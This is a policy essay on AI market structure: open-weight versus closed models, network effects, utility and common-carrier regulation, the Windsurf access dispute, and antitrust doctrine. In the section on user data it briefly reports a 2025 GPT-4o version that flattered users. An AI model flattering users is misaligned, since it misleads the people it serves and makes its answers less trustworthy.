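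However, benchmarks may understate how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Researchers at Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from their own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports. No model met their standards reliably, but the closed models did best on well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis. Mantell and Stewart report that the open-weight models struggled even with those. The test was small, but it comes closer than an index score to measuring the work employers pay for. Published estimates of the lag also start from the day a closed model goes on sale, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

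Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) suggests that a lead of a few months gives closed labs much pricing power only on longer tasks. Mozilla, which promotes open-source AI, used METR's measurements of the longest task a model completes half the time, with length defined as the time a person would need. For closed models this length doubles every 5.5 months, and Mozilla estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind, so the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. When the limit for a closed model was about 12 hours, both open and closed models could do jobs of under eight hours. Mozilla also found that the best open model scored three points below the leader on the Artificial Analysis index and cost 60% as much.

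A lab with a four-month lead has to recover its costs quickly, but it may not need monopoly prices to do so. If a model costs $1 billion to develop, the lab must earn $250 million a month above its running costs to recover that before a competitor matches it. Anthropic's revenue was more than $5 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. A $10 billion model would require $2.5 billion a month above running costs, which is much harder to earn during so short a lead.

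### Whether the followers can keep up

A company that gives away a model's weights can't charge much for access to the model, because anyone with enough chips can run it and sell access too. The company must recover the cost of training another way, perhaps by selling cloud computing, or accept a loss to attract engineers or weaken a rival.

These motives can change quickly. Meta gave away Llama, but Epoch AI's database lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through a programming interface. Alibaba published the weights of smaller models in its Qwen3 series but kept the largest, Qwen3-Max, closed. But Mozilla reports that a major American lab returned to open weights in the summer of 2026, and that the US government considered banning them and decided against it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will win a growing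 share of repetitive automation work, and says their long-term future depends more on economics than on ability.

Chips are another constraint, since most of the leading open-weight models come from China. About 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Open weights ease this shortage, because an American company can download a Chinese model and serve it from American data centres. The Chinese lab still needs chips for experiments and training, and with fewer chips it can try fewer ideas. The delay should grow if labs find improvements mainly by trying many ideas, but it may not if they learn mostly by copying what worked elsewhere.

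Following the leading lab doesn't depend entirely on Chinese labs or free models. Google raised its score on the Epoch index from 157 to 166 in about six weeks in the autumn of 2026, and it sells access to its models, which gives it a way to pay for the next one. If open-weight releases stopped, customers could still choose among the closed labs, and Interconnects counts four substantial ones. Prices would then depend on how hard those four compete, and the market would look more like the oligopoly that Azoulay and colleagues predict than like a railroad monopoly.

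### User data after reinforcement learning

Goldstein and Salib base their case against network effects on how labs now train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a difficult problem many times, and a program checks the answers. Training then strengthens whatever in the model led to the correct ones. Mathematics suits this method well because answers are easy to check. A lab needs good problems and virtual environments where a model can work on them and be scored, but it doesn't need users.

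They also think that more user data brings smaller and smaller benefits, and eventually does harm. Their example is a 2025 version of GPT-4o that flattered users, which they take as a sign that too much training on users' approval makes a model less useful. The two sides never disagreed much on this point, since Vipra and Korinek already thought network effects were weaker than the other forces towards monopoly.

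User data could regain its importance as AI agents spread. An agent that repairs software for a customer leaves a record of what it tried and whether the customer kept the repair, which is much closer to a verified answer than a thumbs-up in a chat. Interconnects suggests that closed labs may apply reinforcement learning directly to such feedback, and calls this the first clear technical area in which they could dominate open-weight models. A company that only publishes weights never sees how most people use them. Goldstein and Salib concede part of this, giving the example of a model that learns an electrician's job by watching video and directing a person's hands. But they doubt that the volume of such data would matter more than the quality of the scoring, and consider the evidence for a data bottleneck weak.

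Their argument also complicates their view of fixed costs. A lab pays to build a training environment once, however many customers later use the model. If environments have replaced user data as the scarce input, the network effect weakens but fixed costs grow. A large established lab then loses its data advantage but gains another, because it can spread the cost of environments over more customers.

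### Different models for different customers

Goldstein and Salib think models are not interchangeable, as the arguments so far have treated them. Claude may be better at writing code while ChatGPT solves a mathematical problem that Claude can't, and some people prefer one model's manner, so customers may keep paying several labs even if one is cheaper or better on average. They cite only one user's blog post for the point about manner.

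Tests on particular tasks give better evidence that models differ. On the hardest setting of the strategy card game *Slay the Spire*, two OpenAI models won 20% and 17% of their games, while the other models in Epoch AI's test won almost none. Few customers choose a model for its skill at card games, but similar gaps on tasks that businesses care about would give each lab some customers of its own.

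Differentiation also changes the cost test. Suppose a programming model and a medical model each need a separate training run costing F. The total cost is 2F plus the cost of answering queries, whether one company owns both models or two companies own one each, so a monopoly saves nothing. A monopoly does save money to the extent that the same research serves both models, which is the economy of scope that Vipra and Korinek stressed. General-purpose models probably share a great deal of research, so Goldstein and Salib go too far when they say that no firm could serve the whole market. One firm could sell several models with different strengths.

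It is harder to judge whether customers would leave a lab that raised its prices. Interconnects reports that many people still pay for the most capable model, but that costs drop enormously once an open model can do a given task. Anthropic's twelvefold growth in a year shows that an established rival such as OpenAI could not capture all new spending, but the figure includes both customers who switched and customers who had never bought AI before. MarketWatch reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by the token, the unit of text that a model processes, and a smaller part comes from subscriptions. Customers who pay by use can easily send their next requests to another lab, although a company that has built its software around one model would first have to check that the software still works with another.

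## Whether utility, common-carrier and essential-facilities law should apply to AI

Competition between several labs weakens the economic case for a utility commission, but it doesn't settle whether utility law should apply to AI. American governments have imposed utility duties on many businesses that were not obviously natural monopolies, including wharves, slaughterhouses and blacksmiths. Lawyers disagree about whether that older practice is a good guide to AI.

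Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, thinks AI qualifies as a public utility. He writes that lawmakers never used a mechanical test to decide which businesses to regulate as utilities. They reasoned by analogy, and the businesses they chose have similar but not identical features. Most sell a service, rather than a good, that other people need for their own work. Competition between suppliers is also limited, whether by natural monopoly, network effects, a need for suppliers to connect with one another (as postal services do), or switching costs so high that a customer has only one practical supplier.

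Foundation models fit this description fairly well, since coding tools and legal research services run on them. Sitaraman quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who foresees "a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water". Open-weight models fit less well, because a customer who has downloaded the weights owns something closer to a good and no longer depends on the developer to keep supplying the model.

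Resemblance to a utility is a weak reason to regulate on its own, though. Sitaraman counts trucking and airlines among the core utility sectors, and Congress deregulated both with good results. But he doesn't think every utility needs the same rules, so for him, calling an industry a utility mainly means that a range of legal tools is available.

### McNish's five conditions

McNish proposes a much stricter definition: he would regulate an asset as a natural monopoly only if it meets all five of his conditions. He had in mind assets such as Google's web index and Facebook's database of posts, but the conditions can also be used to assess foundation models.

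The asset must have economies of scale that never run out, either because average cost keeps falling as output grows or because of network effects. Network effects don't count if people can easily use several services at once. Models probably meet the cost condition, but McNish points out that almost all software would too. Competing products must also be similar. The evidence on this is mixed for models, since the leading ones get similar overall scores but differ on particular tasks.

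McNish's third condition is that the owner can separate the asset from the rest of the business without losing too much. Labs already sell access to their models separately from their own chatbots and coding agents, so a regulator could easily decide where to separate them. How much the labs would lose is harder to estimate, particularly if they start improving their models by training on what their own agents do for customers.

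Models most clearly fail the fourth condition, that the asset has looked like a natural monopoly for long enough. McNish would watch an industry for some time before acting, because innovation often removes the problem. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites estimates by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that OpenAI's share of business spending on model access fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose to 40%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so the exact shares call for some caution, but a change of leader within two years is hard to reconcile with a settled monopoly.

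Finally, regulation must serve a compelling social purpose, and McNish thinks lower prices will almost never be enough. He finds such a purpose in search and social media, where one company's ranking decisions can influence what voters read. Chatbots raise a similar concern, but his remedy is to give people several competing sources, which chatbot users already have.

McNish lists Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services among the pairs of rivals that could settle into workable competition. Narechania and Sitaraman disagree, and they most want to use utility law in the cloud market.

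### From chips to applications

Narechania and Sitaraman find that market concentration is greatest at the bottom of the AI stack. Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells the lithography machines needed to make the smallest chips, at up to $200 million each. Narechania and Sitaraman mainly favor industrial policy as the remedy. Congress committed $52.7 billion to American chip programs in 2022, and they want officials to consider competition when awarding such money, so that subsidies don't just strengthen the leaders. While chips are scarce, the government could also require designers and manufacturers to treat customers equally.

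Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about two thirds of the cloud computing market, according to *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, a 2025 talk by Ramzanali. Data centers are expensive, and customers find it hard to leave. Narechania and Sitaraman report that for some businesses even a 20% discount would not justify the trouble of moving, and that some providers charge customers for taking their data out.

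Narechania and Sitaraman's preferred remedy is structural separation, because a regulator can enforce it easily. In 1906 Congress barred railroads from carrying most goods produced by companies in which they had a stake, so that a railroad could not favor its own coal over another mine's. An equivalent rule would let Google rent out computing power but not also sell the Gemini models that run on it. The regulator would only have to check whether a company owns the forbidden business, whereas enforcing equal treatment means examining thousands of individual decisions.

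Some evidence supports their fear of favoritism. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation that found a large cloud company had given a startup lower priority for advanced chips to serve a model developer that was its partner. But separation could weaken competition. Google is one of the few companies able to challenge OpenAI and Anthropic at the frontier, partly because it owns its data centers. Goldstein and Salib add that Google's in-house chips now challenge Nvidia, so a company that spans several layers can bring competition to the most concentrated layer.

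For models, Narechania and Sitaraman suggest equal-access rules and compulsory sharing of what companies learn from data. In one version, called federated learning, competitors would train a shared model while each kept its data on its own computers. This would help most if user data were the main barrier to entry, which looks less likely now that labs have turned to reinforcement learning. Narechania and Sitaraman don't expect open-weight models to solve the problem, because those models still run on the same few companies' chips and clouds.

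They see a booming market at the application layer but worry that it depends on the layers below. Rules for clouds and models are therefore also their main protection for application companies.

They would add two forms of ownership to these rules. In a public option, the government would supply a resource such as computing power on open terms, alongside private companies. In a cooperative, the users would own the business and share its profits. Goldstein and Salib doubt that a public lab would do well at the frontier, where it would have to outbid private labs for engineers and chips, though they would support one with a goal that the market neglects. They also note that frontier labs put all their profits into research, so a cooperative would have nothing to distribute unless it cut that research. Their doubts apply less to a public cloud for universities and small companies, which would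 not need to outcompete OpenAI.

### A model provider as common carrier

Common carriage is narrower than regulation by a utility commission. Common carriers, such as the old railroads, must serve everyone on reasonable terms and without unjust discrimination. English courts placed a similar duty on innkeepers by the fourteenth century. Ramzanali and Rajan would apply common carriage to companies that sell access to foundation models, and their main example is Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf.

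Windsurf sold a coding agent that relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude models, while Anthropic sold a competing agent, Claude Code. By April 2025 Windsurf had annualized revenue of $100 million, and OpenAI was negotiating to buy it for about $3 billion. Within a month of reports that OpenAI and Windsurf had agreed on a deal, Anthropic told Windsurf it would cut off direct access to some Claude models within five days. A spokesperson said Anthropic was prioritizing capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

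The proposed rule would forbid unreasonable differences in price, speed or access between "similarly situated" customers, including the provider's own products. A lab could still charge more for faster service. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) call for much the same rule in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*.

Anthropic might still have been able to cut off Windsurf under Ramzanali and Rajan's rule, though they write that it could not have. Anthropic could argue that a company about to join OpenAI, its main rival, was not in the same position as other customers, especially since OpenAI might have used Claude's answers to train its own models. A railroad could not normally refuse freight because a competitor owned it, but carrying the freight did not help the competitor build a better railroad. The draft law would need to say whether ownership by a rival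 is a good reason to refuse service.

This is also only one case, and Windsurf survived it. OpenAI's purchase fell through for other reasons, another company bought what remained of the business, and Windsurf later offered more than 20 models, with a default based on Claude. But some users left during the dispute. A sudden refusal can badly hurt a startup even when it has other suppliers, and a strict natural monopoly test misses this kind of harm.

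### Dangerous customers and free speech

A duty to serve everyone conflicts with a lab's need to refuse people who want help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Carriers have always had some freedom to refuse dangerous cargo, and Ramzanali and Rajan intend a similar exception. Their draft excludes companies that are controlled by foreign adversaries or are on sanctions lists. But its clause on malicious activity is badly worded. Read literally, the clause means only that the law doesn't require providers to guard against such activity, though it was evidently meant to allow them to.

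If labs had to serve every customer, an exception for dangerous ones would be hard to apply however it was worded. A lab often can't recognize a dangerous customer in advance, because the requests may each be legal and dangerous only as a series. If the exception covers only proven crimes, the lab may have to keep answering until after the harm is done. Extending it to anything the lab considers risky would let the lab refuse to serve a rival's security-testing product as too dangerous while selling a similar one itself. A regulator could reduce this abuse by requiring the lab to apply the same safety rules to its own products, but would then need enough expertise to judge those rules.

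Free speech is a further obstacle. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court sent back two cases about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or rank posts, because the lower courts had not examined the laws' full range of applications. But the majority wrote that selecting and arranging other people's posts in a feed is protected expression, and that a state may not interfere merely to create what it considers a better balance of views.

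An AI developer trains its model to prefer some answers and refuse others, so it could argue that a law dictating those answers interferes with its own expression. A telephone company would have difficulty making this argument because it doesn't choose what callers say. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a model's output counts as the developer's speech. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that the answer might differ when a company leaves decisions about content to an AI tool.

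The objection is strongest against a law that requires politically balanced answers or forbids a lab from refusing lawful requests. It is weaker against a rule that a lab must sell the same model, with the same refusals, to Windsurf and its competitors at the same price, because that rule would regulate the terms of sale and not the model's answers.

### Essential facilities

A company that has lost access to a model or cloud could also sue under existing antitrust law, using the essential facilities doctrine. The usual test comes from *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), in which a federal appeals court considered AT&T's refusal to connect a long-distance competitor to its local telephone lines. The competitor must show that:

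1. a monopolist controls the essential facility;
2. the competitor can't practically or reasonably duplicate it;
3. the monopolist has denied the competitor use of it; and
4. the monopolist could feasibly provide it.

The essential-facilities doctrine goes back to *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912). A group of railroads had bought the bridges and terminals through which trains crossed the Mississippi at St. Louis, and the Supreme Court ordered them to admit other railroads on reasonable terms. In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), a power company refused to sell wholesale electricity to towns that wanted to run their own systems, and refused to carry other suppliers' power to them over its lines. The Court held that this violated antitrust law.

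The Supreme Court was much less sympathetic in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a dispute over a local telephone company's service to its rivals. It said it had never recognized the essential facilities doctrine and saw no need to recognize or reject it. It worried that forced sharing would discourage investment and make judges set the terms of trade, and it thought the doctrine unnecessary where a regulator could already order access. McNish reads *Trinko* as leaving room mainly for cases where a monopolist inexplicably ends an established business relationship.

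A 2019 article by Kamila Benzina, cited by Narechania and Sitaraman, treats rented cloud infrastructure as an essential facility. The high cost of data centers helps satisfy the second part of the test, since a startup can't afford to duplicate Amazon's. But the first part fails when several companies sell similar computing power and none is a monopolist. Separate owners can sometimes satisfy this part, as the St. Louis railroads did by controlling their crossing together, but a court would need evidence that the cloud companies were acting jointly rather than each making its own decisions.

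Nvidia comes closer to being a monopolist, but the essential-facilities doctrine protects competitors, and most labs that want Nvidia's chips are its customers. A lab that receives fewer chips than it wants would also struggle to prove a denial, because Nvidia sells to many labs.

For access to models, the Windsurf case shows the same weakness. Anthropic clearly denied access, and it could have continued providing it unless it really was short of capacity. It had also ended an established relationship, as *Trinko* seems to require. But a 40% share is too small for a monopoly under the usual American standards. In a 1945 opinion, Judge Learned Hand considered 90% of a market enough, 60% doubtful and 33% certainly not enough. Windsurf could also offer its users other labs' models.

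Stucke and Ezrachi argue in *Antitrust & AI supply chains* that earlier technology markets show it is far easier to keep a market open to competition than to reopen it. Essential facilities law is poorly suited to keeping markets open, because a plaintiff can't succeed until a firm has acquired a monopoly.

### Would regulation slow innovation?

Goldstein and Salib argue that utility regulation would be a mistake even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly. They describe utility regulation as the government accepting one dominant firm and controlling its price and quality. Relying on one firm might save the cost of duplicate training, but experts disagree deeply about which research will work. Goldstein and Salib think the only way to find out is to let many companies make large bets, most of which will fail.

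They also rely on work by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics. In Aghion and Howitt's 1992 model, a successful innovator earns monopoly profits until someone produces something better. In simplified form, the value of an innovation is

V = π / (r + λ)

where π is the yearly profit, r is the interest rate and λ is the expected number of times a year that a new innovation replaces the old one. Suppose that a better model would earn $3 billion a year above its running costs, that the interest rate is 10%, and that a lead lasts six months on average, so λ is 2. The innovation is worth 3/2.1, or about $1.4 billion, and a lab would spend $1 billion to develop it. If a regulator halves the profit, the value falls to about $700 million and the lab leaves the project alone.

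More monopoly power doesn't always mean more innovation, because a company with no rivals can keep selling its existing products. Goldstein and Salib therefore look for a "sweet spot" with some competition but not too much, an idea that Aghion, Howitt and others developed more fully in a 2005 paper. They suggest that the current market, with roughly four frontier labs and others close behind, may be near it, but they don't measure this. The theory is a good reason to fear price controls during a period of rapid progress, but it doesn't establish whether four labs are better than three or eight.

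Much of this objection also doesn't apply to what Sitaraman and others propose. Separation, equal access and interoperability rules don't require the government to choose a monopolist or set its prices. Goldstein and Salib accept that tools designed to increase competition fit their analysis. Narechania and Sitaraman expect such rules to increase innovation, because more companies will invest in applications if their suppliers can't suddenly favor their own competing applications.

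But equal-access rules can lead back to price control. Suppose a lab spends $3 running its model for a coding job, charges everyone $9 for that use, and sells the finished job through its own agent for $10. An independent company that spends another $2 to complete the job has costs of $11 and loses $1. The lab's agent division makes the same loss on paper, but the lab as a whole spends only $5 and makes a $5 profit, so it can survive at prices that drive the independent company out, even though everyone pays the same for the model. A regulator who wants to prevent this has to decide whether $9 is too much, or else bar the lab from selling agents. For now, competition between labs makes such a price hard to sustain, because the independent company can rent a different model. Equal access without price control is therefore most practical while several suppliers remain.

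### What would need a new statute

Some of these measures are possible under existing American law. Courts can order access or separation as a remedy in an antitrust case, but only after someone proves a violation. Narechania and Sitaraman think judges could also extend the common law of carriers to AI. Government agencies can write equal-access conditions into their purchasing contracts. Even a public cloud might not need a new law. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* describes Joel Dodge's argument that the president could obtain the hardware under the Defense Production Act. Running the cloud for long would still require funding from Congress.

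A neutrality rule for the whole industry is more doubtful without new legislation. Ramzanali and Rajan think the FTC could try to issue one under its power over unfair competition, but they expect a lawsuit. In 2024 a federal court in Texas set aside the FTC's ban on non-compete agreements, holding that the agency had no authority to make such a rule. An appeals court also struck down the Federal Communications Commission's net neutrality rules in January 2025, because it did not consider broadband a carrier service under the existing statute. A model that writes its own answers looks even less like a carrier service. States may be freer to act, since California's net neutrality law survived a challenge in 2022.

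Congress would have to act before a federal commission could license AI developers, set their prices or separate cloud businesses from model businesses across the industry. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed legislation on licensing and separation. Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*, compares her plan to the 1933 law that separated commercial from investment banking, and reports that the plan would require federal charters and safety testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that AI companies would also have to give board seats to unions and public representatives.
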